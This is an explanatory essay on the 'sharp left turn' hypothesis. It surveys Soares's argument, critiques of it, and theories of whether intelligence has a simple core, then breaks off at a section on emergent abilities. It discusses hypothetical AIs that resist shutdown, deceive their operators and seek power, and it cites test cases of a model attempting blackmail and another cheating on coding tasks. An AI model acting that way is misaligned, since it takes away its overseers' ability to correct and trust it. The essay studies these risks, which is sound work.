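# Theories of intelligence and the likelihood of a sharp left turn in AI capability

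## What a sharp left turn is and which parts of the claim a theory can test

A sharp left turn is a hypothesised event in which an AI system's abilities spread rapidly to many new domains while its alignment fails to carry over. Capability means what a system can do when it tries, and researchers measure it by success on tasks. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend. Nate Soares named the event in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was warning about advanced AI long before neural networks became the leading way to build it. Much of the argument since then has taken place on the internet forum LessWrong, whose reference page for the term, *Sharp Left Turn*, lists two dozen posts from June 2022 to March 2026.

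The hypothesis matters because developers can test their safety methods only on the systems they have. If a sharp left turn lies ahead, good results on those systems are poor evidence that the methods will work on the systems that come after it.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and its outputs are scored with a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad. The training algorithm then computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch. This method is called gradient descent. A language model is first trained this way to predict what comes next in an enormous body of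 text, and then on tasks where the score reflects whether people or automatic checks approve of its answers.

Gradient descent adjusts a network using only its training examples. The network's behaviour in other situations depends on generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training did not contain. The difference between the training situations and later ones is called distribution shift. Two networks can score identically on every training example and still behave differently after the shift. So a network can pass every test its developers thought of and still have learned a goal they did not intend.

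### Soares's argument

Soares begins by guessing that at some point a team will have a system that generalises far beyond its training, mastering physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. The system probably won't need explicit training for its most skilled feats. His precedent is humans, who reached the Moon although their ancestors were never selected for skill at rocket engineering.

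He illustrates the other half of the claim with an imaginary company. Its staff train AI systems in many games and simulations to pursue goals stated in English. The systems learn to accept removal from a game when certain characters order it, to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities grow rapidly outside its training. Whatever the staff did to stop it from fooling itself about unlikely dangers still works, but the system is no longer willing to be shut down and starts to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

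To explain why skill would survive the change but good conduct wouldn't, Soares starts with skill. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and he believes that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about apples in bags. Almost any sufficiently rich training would therefore push a system towards the same state. He calls this state an attractor well, after the physics term for a state that a system drifts towards from many starting points, and the sharp left turn is the slide into it. If he is right, a single, fairly simple way of forming beliefs and choosing actions works in most domains. Participants in the debate call this a core of general intelligence.

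The well does not determine what the system is optimising for, since a good planner can plan for nearly anything. Soares calls the goal a free parameter, and he sees no comparably strong pull towards what the developers want. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason for this asymmetry in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). When a network holds a false belief, reality "hits back": predictions fail, the loss goes up, and gradient descent corrects the belief. But a goal that fits the training cases and diverges from the intended one elsewhere causes no failed predictions, so nothing corrects it.

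The argument so far would explain only why good behaviour might not carry over to new situations. Soares makes the stronger claim that the system will override its restraints. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, holds resources and keeps its options open. The incentives to do these things are called instrumental because they are means to other ends, and convergent because very different goals lead to them. A trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with these incentives. Soares expects the habit to disappear, just as people stop making a customary arithmetic mistake once they learn arithmetic properly.

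Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) gives this step more mechanical detail. Karnofsky describes a training method he chose for its apparent safety, in which a much larger language model learns to imitate one alignment researcher, Alice. Soares expects trouble even here, because human text is full of people removing obstacles and gaining options, and a network that predicts Alice's research picks up those patterns early. Her decency is harder to learn because the text rarely shows her in a situation that would test it. A person who secretly wanted to conquer the world would also decline to rob strangers, since robbery is a bad way to achieve that goal. The network can therefore predict the text without representing Alice's real restraint. Once the system works on problems beyond its training, errors in its goal-seeking tend to get noticed because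 it isn't making progress, but errors in its restraint produce no such sign. Karnofsky finds this plausible, though much less likely than Soares does, mainly because he doubts that good research requires so much reflection on one's own aims.

A commenter under Soares's original post pointed out a weakness in the argument. Even if accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals each have a logical structure, it isn't clear why a network would acquire both at about the same time. The commenter drew a parallel with physics. Matter and energy are equivalent, but someone who predicted before the industrial revolution that huge new supplies of energy would soon mean huge new supplies of matter would have been badly wrong, because it takes an enormous amount of energy to make a little matter. Likewise, a system might become a superhuman scientist long before it became a determined pursuer of its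 own ends. A theory of intelligence should let us predict whether it would.

Soares's central analogy is with evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring and its relatives'. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their surroundings both habits served fitness, though apes could not reason about it. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented contraception so that they could enjoy sex without having children. In the analogy, natural selection stands for gradient descent, fitness for the developers' objective, and contraception for what a system does with its new abilities. Soares also uses this history to argue that the change was sudden,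 because the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo carried began to climb sharply with the arrival of one species. Critics dispute nearly every part of the comparison, and much of the disagreement is about how human abilities actually grew.

### The claim in parts

In August 2022 a group of researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broke the hypothesis into three claims, adding two optional sub-claims that make it more alarming:

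- Capabilities generalise far. Some AI system performs impressively in many domains for which nobody optimised it, and needs no tuning for each.
  - Optionally, its abilities in different domains generalise at the same time.
  - Optionally, they do so in a phase transition, an abrupt change and not a gradual climb.
- Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition.
- People cannot intervene. Either the change is too fast for them to notice (or they aren't paying attention), or they notice and cannot fix the problem in time.

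The breakdown is useful because each line can be false while the others are true. A system might generalise very far over several years, one field after another, leaving its developers ample time to find out which methods still worked. That would satisfy the claim about far generalisation but neither of its options. A system's abilities might also jump in a week and its alignment jump with them. That would be dramatic, but it would not be a sharp left turn.

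The DeepMind group also proposed mechanisms. Capabilities could generalise far if a system did much of its learning outside the training process, as human culture grows outside the genome and much faster. For example, a model might keep notes for itself, or find better ways to reason and reuse them. The change could be abrupt if a system had been improving steadily at many things but was held back in all of them by one missing skill, such as understanding its own situation well enough to plan around it. Once the system gained that skill, it could use a lot of its existing ability at once.

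Learning outside training also connects growing ability to failing alignment. In a follow-up essay, Soares considers an objection he attributes to the researcher Vivek Hebbar, apologizing for any distortion. The objection is that every step of gradient descent teaches a system a little about how to succeed and a little about what its trainers want, so the two should improve together if the measure of success is good enough. Soares replies that this assumes the gains in ability come from gradient descent. He expects many of them to come from elsewhere, just as most modern human skill is stored in textbooks and institutions and very little of it in DNA. Trainers who rely on gradients to correct bad behavior would then be correcting a process that no longer produced most of the gains.

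It is easy to confuse all this with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, the improved version redesigns itself again, and so on. Soares rules out the equation in a footnote. Self-improvement is one way to take a sharp left turn, but humans left the other animals behind with neither the understanding nor the control of their own brains that it would require. The forum's entry on the subject, LessWrong's *recursive self improvement*, draws the same line: passing knowledge from one generation to the next is a kind of self-improvement and is not recursive. According to Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, MIRI leaned on the idea in earlier years mostly to answer people who thought AI could never far exceed human ability, and an AI might become lethal well before it could make sense of its own workings. (A commenter objected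 to the history. MIRI, under its former name, had planned to build a self-improving AI itself.)

Fast progress is also distinct from a sharp left turn. Karnofsky expects AI development to become explosively fast by any normal standard, but one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky is over the likelihood of a sharp left turn that opens a massive gap between AI systems and their supervisors. A steep rise in test scores is relevant to the claim about capabilities, but it does not by itself show whether alignment keeps up.

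AI could still be dangerous if the hypothesis is false. A system with bad goals could do great harm even after its capabilities rose slowly and predictably, if people failed to act on what they saw.

### What would count against it

In another footnote, Soares addresses the suspicion that nothing could change his mind. He says in advance that he would not be moved by a finding that language models learn to answer moral questions as readily as other questions. His model predicts that systems will do better and better on such tests before a sharp left turn, and he thinks the improvement will create false confidence. He might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of capability with no sharp left turn, though he can't say what the thresholds are and hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to be of use. He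 also writes that "technical understanding of intelligence could undermine" his model, but he does not describe what such an understanding would look like.

He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is evidence we already have.

The fullest recent statement of the complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published that year and which makes a broader case than the 2022 post. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, not for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and they call a theory of deep learning without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares declare each new development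 compatible with what they had always thought. Soares's standing answer, which he and Bensinger wrote down in 2022, is that critics should ask for his predictions beforehand. He says he has offered this since 2015 and hardly anyone has accepted. He also says that MIRI too expected GPT-3 to give acceptable answers to simple ethical problems.

Both sides are partly right. Soares can reasonably treat polite behaviour as weak evidence, since developers train for politeness and would see it whether or not the underlying goals were good. By the same reasoning, misconduct that appears in spite of training is more informative. The book's online appendix counts such misconduct in favour of the theory, citing a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in tests and another that cheated on programming tasks. But if finding bad behaviour raises the probability of a hypothesis, then looking hard and failing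 to find it must lower that probability, at least a little.

The hypothesis as a whole is hard to test, but its premises are much easier to test. Soares and Karnofsky tried to find a test for one of them, the premise that useful research requires a dangerous degree of goal-seeking. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems made a leading contribution to serious alignment research while they still seemed silly in many ways and showed little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if such work was noticeably absent while AI was producing strong papers in other sciences. Soares agreed that a signal of this general kind could exist, but he was less hopeful that it would be clear, because he thinks people have often mistaken hopeless alignment work for good work.

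### Four kinds of theory

"Technical understanding of intelligence" could mean several things, and they bear on different premises.

Formal accounts of ideal agents are the most abstract. A mathematician defines an environment and a standard of success, then proves what any agent that meets the standard must be like. Such theorems bear on whether capability has an attractor and, if so, whether the attractor includes coherent pursuit of a goal or only accurate belief. Their weakness is that the ideal agent is far from anything gradient descent produces.

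Theories of how networks learn start from the training process. They try to explain which solution gradient descent finds among the many that fit the data, in what order abilities appear, and how suddenly. A good theory could let researchers forecast an abrupt change from earlier measurements, or show that apparent jumps in test scores come from gradual underlying changes.

Mechanistic accounts, which come from the field of interpretability, explain what the parts of a trained network compute. They could show whether a network has anything like a goal, and whether its restraints depend on the same parts as its skills.

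The analogy depends a good deal on whether our ancestors gained a new general faculty or mostly a better way of accumulating what others had learned. Evolutionary biology, anthropology and neuroscience each offer accounts of how human intelligence arose that bear on this question.

An advance in any of these fields can change the probability of a sharp left turn or help people get through one. Soares mostly discusses the second. He thinks interpretability would solve the problem only if its tools still worked on the difficult concepts of a system after the turn, the system's design let people aim it at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. He praises John Wentworth's search for a common format that all minds use for concepts, because success would let people read the concepts of an alien mind, but he doubts that it will succeed. Results of this sort could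 make the future much safer without changing the likelihood of the turn. A proof that skill doesn't require goal-seeking would lower that likelihood but wouldn't give anyone a new tool.

Someone who has to judge a new theorem or finding therefore needs answers to these questions:

1. Does general intelligence have a simple core, towards which most training leads?
2. Do abilities arrive abruptly, and in many domains together?
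3. Can an AI system keep learning without its trainers, so that its abilities outgrow what training can correct?
4. Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently, or does consistency lag behind skill?
5. Are there good reasons to think that goals generalise less far than skills?
6. In experiments, how well do trained values carry over to new situations?
7. Would people notice a failure, and respond in time?
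8. How far should a single new result move the overall estimate, when it bears on only one or two of the questions above?

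## Testing whether general intelligence has a simple core

Soares's attractor well exists only if many kinds of skill share a foundation. If they do, a network that trains on enough varied tasks should become good at both physics and persuasion for the same reason, and we should expect its abilities to generalise far. If they don't, a network has to learn each field more or less separately, and its developers get many chances to see what it is becoming good at.

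### The case for a core and the case for many skills

Yudkowsky states the claim most plainly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work. His evidence is that general intelligence exists. He argues that the Moon landings would be very odd if a brain were only "a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions". He thinks the structure can be simple because the world is orderly, and the same methods work wherever there is order to exploit.

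Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky argues more specifically that a competent mind needs an accurate picture of its environment, a method for improving that picture, and a way of working out which actions lead to which results. He thinks each of these has something like a single right answer, and that even a simple training process will push a system towards it. But a system could have one without the others. For example, a weather model has an excellent picture of the atmosphere and no means of learning about anything else.

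Soares adds that a system needn't acquire the whole core. Humans outdo chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks even though, in his view, human thought is still far from ideal. Allowing for partial acquisition makes the idea more plausible but harder to test, since a system that does a lot of sloppy thinking could still have part of the core.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that language models have so far shown many capabilities but no general intelligence. It compares the models with calculators. A calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic and easily beats people at it, but we don't call it intelligent, because it can't adapt one method into another. A gifted mathematician may calculate badly and still see the same idea in many places, as physicists did when they reused the inverse-square law for gravity, electrostatics and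 acoustics. Krakauer and colleagues expect training against endless benchmarks to produce a huge number of capabilities without this ability to reuse one idea across many problems.

They think humans have something like a core. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect a sharp left turn from a later system that acquired such a core. The mathematical work bears mostly on whether a core exists, which is a separate question from whether gradient descent finds it.

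### The ideal agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses each part of that definition mathematically. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. A cleverer agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins are biased.

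An environment can be random, as this one is, provided that a computer program can generate its probabilities. Legg and Hutter also require that the rewards in any environment never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. The complexity K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight:

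$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, E is the set of all environments, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The sum Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5. A generalist that earned 0.7 in all three would score 0.7 × 0.875, or 0.6125, and would count as more intelligent. A specialist in the 3-bit environment would score only 0.125. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, is roughly like this last specialist. A program for chess takes many bits, so chess has a tiny weight, and Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led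 to reward.

The formula measures generality, which doesn't require a core. An agent that earned 1, 0.45 and 0 in the three environments would also score 0.6125. So would an agent made of three unrelated programs that each earned 0.7 in their own environment, as long as something switched between them. Legg and Hutter deliberately put no restriction on how an agent works inside.

A better argument for a core comes from the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI. It extends Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff began publishing in 1964. Solomonoff's method takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and combines their weighted predictions of what comes next. For example, an intelligence test might include the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "add 2" predicts 10,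 while a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. Both rules count toward the prediction, but the polynomial takes more bits to write down, so 10 gets far more weight. AIXI applies the same weighting to environments. At each turn it considers all the environments that fit its history and takes the action with the highest expected future reward across them, using those weights. Hutter proved that it converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can.

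So one short definition covers every computable environment, as people who think intelligence has a simple core would hope, but it can't be computed. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires knowing whether any shorter program would eventually finish with the same output, and no procedure can determine that for every program. Even if we knew the length of every shortest program, AIXI's calculation of future rewards would be impractically long. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this incomputability also makes it hard to build a practical test from the formula.

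There is also a short proof that no predictor a computer can run is good at everything. For any such predictor of binary sequences, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong, yet the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, since its program is just the predictor plus an instruction to flip the answer. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some fairly simple sequence, and handling all sequences up to a given complexity takes a predictor of about that complexity. These sequences are contrived, and nature probably contains few of them, so the proof doesn't rule out a simple core that works in our world. But it means that AIXI's short definition is a poor guide to how simple a real machine could be. A real machine needs shortcuts, and AIXI's definition doesn't settle whether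 the shortcuts for physics would also work for persuasion.

The weights are open to dispute too. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But the length is an exponent in their formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as the basis for the definition. Two people who use the same formula with different weights can disagree about which agent is more general.

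AIXI is defined as an agent that maximizes the reward it receives from its environment. A network trained by gradient descent to score well may have learned some other goal, so the theory of AIXI can't be used to predict what goal a trained system will have. The theory is consistent with Soares's claim that the goal is a free parameter, because one can change the rewards without changing the rest of AIXI. But it isn't evidence for his claim, because Legg and Hutter built the separation between the rewards and the rest of the agent into their framework.

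### What a merely competent agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more useful theorem, about agents that are good but not perfect. A world model here approximates the probability that each action leads from one state of the environment to another.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two possible actions, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay fixed. The agent sees the complete state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. It is given a goal, which can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might be asked either to carry out a repair in a set order or to find an engineer and report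 the fault. If the agent has a failure rate of δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could achieve.

Given all that, anyone who can question the agent can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an action works half the time and the agent handles goals of depth 51 perfectly, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half of the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.14. For a perfect agent at depth 5,001, the bound is 0.01. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, however, the bound at depth 51 is 0.006, six times the true value, so an agent can be competent and know almost nothing about rare events.

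In the proof, we offer the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose the agent is a robot, and we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it. The robot can press a left-hand button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most 30 times. Or it can press a right-hand button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. We then repeat the offer with other thresholds in place of 30. The threshold at which the robot switches buttons is close to the number of times the door will open in 100 pushes, so if it switches at about 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. The method uses only the robot's choices, so it works for any design and any training history. It also doesn't need the assumptions about rational preferences that coherence theorems rely on.

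Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents that violated their assumptions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at the rate we would expect from the theorem.

The result supports part of Yudkowsky's view. Two agents built in entirely different ways must encode nearly the same probabilities if both are good at long tasks in the same environment. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, so practising a few tasks can force an agent to learn enough to plan, in principle, for any goal in that environment. This is a plausible mechanism for far generalisation.

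It falls well short of a core, however. The theorem covers one environment at a time, so a robot that has learned about doors may have no way to learn about proteins. Richens and colleagues stress that the agent may not use the model for planning, since they prove only that the model is present in the agent's behaviour. They argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one, because the agent has to know which variables cause which. Moving from software to biology is surely such a change. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

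They conclude that an agent can't be reliably good at long tasks in a domain until it has learned how the domain works, which is a reason to doubt sudden mastery. If existing data are not enough to learn this, the agent has to experiment, and it can learn only as fast as the experiments produce results.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since removed two of the assumptions, allowing the agent to act at random and to see only part of the state. It shows that a random agent must still learn its environment, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that chose between our two buttons by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The result wasn't obvious in advance. A randomised test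 for prime numbers needs only fairly elementary number theory, while the corresponding efficient test without randomness relies on deeper algebra, so a random agent might conceivably have managed without learning its environment.

He also needs far fewer goals, since the number grows exponentially with depth rather than doubly exponentially, as in the original statement. This makes the theorem relevant to less general agents. But it is still about what an agent has learned of one environment, and a theorem about how agents learn new environments would support the idea of a core much more.

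### No free lunch, and intelligence as learning speed

The no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, show that no learning method is best at everything. For example, suppose all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely, and we see 0, 0 and have to guess the third bit. One method guesses that the pattern will continue, and another guesses that it will break. Since 000 and 001 are equally likely, each method is right half the time. The same holds for longer sequences and more sophisticated methods. Averaged over every possible pattern, a method's successes are balanced by its failures.

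Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their co-authors use the theorem to argue against the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised and that the brain can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. They write that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had earlier replied to similar arguments, saying that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence and that brains are "extremely general".

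Hassabis has the stronger argument where a sharp left turn is concerned, because that would require mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology, none of which involves predicting patternless sequences. The theorem applies to an average over all possible worlds, nearly all of which have no order to learn from. Yudkowsky limits his claim to orderly environments, and Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple ones, so the theorem affects neither. It does imply that any core must contain assumptions about the kind of world it will operate in. If a few broad assumptions are enough, such as that simple patterns tend to continue, one core could serve many fields. If each field needs its own assumptions, Goldfeder and his co-authors are right in practice, even though their theorem doesn't prove it.

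In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He measures it over a stated range of tasks and takes into account what was built into the system and how much experience it needed. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. Legg and Hutter's formula would also tend to score the faster learner higher, since it starts collecting reward sooner. Unlike Chollet's measure, though, their formula would give an even higher score to a program that came with the winning strategy already installed.

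LeCun holds a similar view. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his argument that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training. That standard seems too strict for describing the danger, since a system could cause a catastrophe with skills it acquired very inefficiently. But Chollet's definition suggests what a core would do. A system that gained one should need fewer and fewer examples to learn each new field, including fields that have little in common with those it already knows, while a system that was only collecting skills would keep needing about as many.

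### What benchmark scores have in common

Many recent studies test something easier to measure, whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. They should if some models have more of a general ability than others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They compute how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across many models, then look for a small number of hidden variables that would account for the correlations.

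The simplest version of this test is principal component analysis, in which each benchmark contributes one unit of variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses 12 benchmarks, and a single weighted average of the scores accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79.4%. To find out how many components are more than noise, the researchers also ran a parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and counts a component only if it is larger than 95% of its random counterparts. The first component, at 9.53, was far above its threshold of 1.79, while the second, at 0.91, was below its threshold of 1.57. So a single number describes the models' results on these benchmarks quite well.

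Early studies disagreed on this. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reported three factors, which roughly matched comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reported a very strong general factor, but only after the researchers added a second, narrower factor. Their first statistical model had given impossible values, and a model with one factor fitted badly.

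Most later studies find one factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one in Danish-language tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in an unusually large sample of models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share of variance explained by one factor, and contrasts it with the 40–60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in humans. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) is a partial exception, because its parallel analysis retained up to three components.

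| Analysis | Data | Method | Share of the largest factor | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | a range of language tasks | exploratory factor analysis | 33% | 3 |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities* | 12 tests | bifactor model | 65.6% | 1 general, 1 narrow |
| *Danoliteracy* | 8 Danish-language scenarios | principal components, then factor analysis | 75% | 1 |
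| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | principal axis factoring | 75% | 1 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | principal components | 90.0% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | a dataset called WILD | principal components | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 12 benchmarks | principal components | 79.4% | 1 |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because principal components include the noise peculiar to each benchmark, while principal axis factoring counts only what the benchmarks share. The percentages also depend heavily on which benchmarks are chosen. The five used for the 90% figure don't include MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. Elsewhere in the same study, MMLU-Pro has a correlation of only 0.04 with HumanEval, a test of programming. A set with more weakly correlated pairs like this one would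 give a smaller first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* similarly concludes from its own result that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

A bigger problem with treating any of this as evidence for a core is that models differ enormously in how much computing power and data they were trained with, and training with more improves nearly every skill. Scores can therefore rise together even if the skills are separate, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both grow with age. Suppose that ten skills are entirely separate inside a network, so that improving one does nothing for the others. Suppose also that 80% of the variation in each score comes from differences in computing power and data, and the other 20% is specific to that skill. Any two scores will then have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component will account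 for 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 of the 10 units of variation, or 82%. That is more than in all but one of the analyses in the table, even though these imaginary models have no core.

Shared training data has the same effect. Developers train on much the same public text and then work on the same popular skills, especially mathematics and programming. A developer who is thorough on one of these skills tends to be thorough on all of them. Scores also seem to depend on what a developer chose to teach. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) examined 35 Japanese and multilingual models and found that scores varied widely on arithmetic, programming and factual knowledge, where a model either has the specialised skill or doesn't, but varied little on reading comprehension and common sense.

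Factor analysis can also miss a core that exists, because it describes only differences between models. If every model had the same core to the same degree, the core would cause none of the differences in their scores, and no general factor would appear. A large first component is therefore about as likely without a core as with one, and finding one should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a core exists. Comparing models trained with equal computing power on different data, to see whether those that were better at mathematics were still better at history, would be much more informative.

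### Uneven abilities and the insides of networks

Models can fit a single ranking and still each have very uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall. It got full or nearly full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

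A human with that profile would be a rare medical case, and the profile counts against the simplest version of the core, in which all abilities rise together. But the model lacks long-term memory because, in ordinary use, a language model's parameters don't change after training, so it can keep lasting memories only in notes. This tells us little about whether its reasoning in different fields shares a foundation. Weak results in a field that needs no new memory, and on which the model had plenty of data, would be better evidence against a core. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. More recently, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that reasoning keeps getting more general and that models still can't learn from experience, according to The Decoder. If he is right, the gap that Hendrycks found has persisted despite considerable progress elsewhere.

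Ideally we would look inside a network and see whether it uses the same parts for different skills. Krakauer and colleagues rely on a remark by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After tracing how a model produced its answers, the researchers reported massive complexity even in simple contexts, and an enormous tangle of causes that they could not faithfully simplify. We would expect this if the model used a great many separate tricks, but also if it used a simple method that gradient descent had implemented untidily. The researchers could also have been viewing a simple method at the wrong level of detail, since a complete wiring diagram of a computer would look very complicated even if the computer were running a ten-line program.

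Richens and colleagues cite work in which researchers decoded the state of a game board from a network's internal activity, although nobody had given the network a model of the game. In work of this kind, researchers also alter the internal representation and check that the network's choices change as though the board had changed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists representations common to different models among the signs that a general theory is within reach. These findings support the view that competent systems converge on the same picture of the world, but they don't show that the systems converge on a method of learning or planning. Models that share most of their training text might well develop similar representations anyway.

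### Findings that would change the estimate

A transfer experiment would be the most direct test. Researchers could train several copies of a model with equal computing power, give each extra practice in a different field, and count how many examples each then needs to learn a field that none of them has seen. It would be evidence for a core if practice in programming let a model learn chemistry or negotiation from far fewer examples, and if this benefit grew as models became more capable. It would be evidence against a core if the benefit were confined to fields with shared content, such as algebra and physics. The test fields would have to be new to the model, which is difficult to arrange when it has read most of the internet.

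Interpretability could supply a similar test. If researchers disabled a modest set of components and a model lost its ability to plan in games, laboratory work and conversation, while keeping its knowledge of each, that would be good evidence for a common planner. If the model lost that ability in only one field at a time, whichever components they disabled, that would point to separate skills. Model size matters because small networks may rely on task-specific tricks only because they lack the capacity or training for anything better.

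A new analysis of benchmark scores deserves attention only if it controls for spending and data. If a general factor remained after those controls and also predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of task, that would be evidence for a simple core. If the factor mostly disappeared, that would remove a popular argument for a simple core but wouldn't prove that there isn't one.

The missing mathematical result is a theorem about learning across many environments. A proof that any efficient learner in a broad and realistic class of environments must contain the same compact method would be stronger evidence for a simple core than further improvements to the world-model theorem. A proof that such a learner must carry a separate set of assumptions for each kind of environment would be about as strong as evidence against one. The relevance of either proof would depend first on the class of environments.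 If the class contains mostly environments without order, or so few environments that a lookup table would be enough, the theorem has little bearing on what gradient descent will find.

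## Testing whether abilities arrive abruptly

Even if general intelligence has a simple core, a network might acquire it gradually, without the abrupt change that the DeepMind group listed as an optional part of the hypothesis.

An ability can appear abruptly with size, when it is missing from one model but present in another ten times as large, or with time, when a single model gains it within a few thousand training steps. Developers can still test the larger model before they release it, but a change during training may happen between two tests.

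### The dispute over emergent abilities

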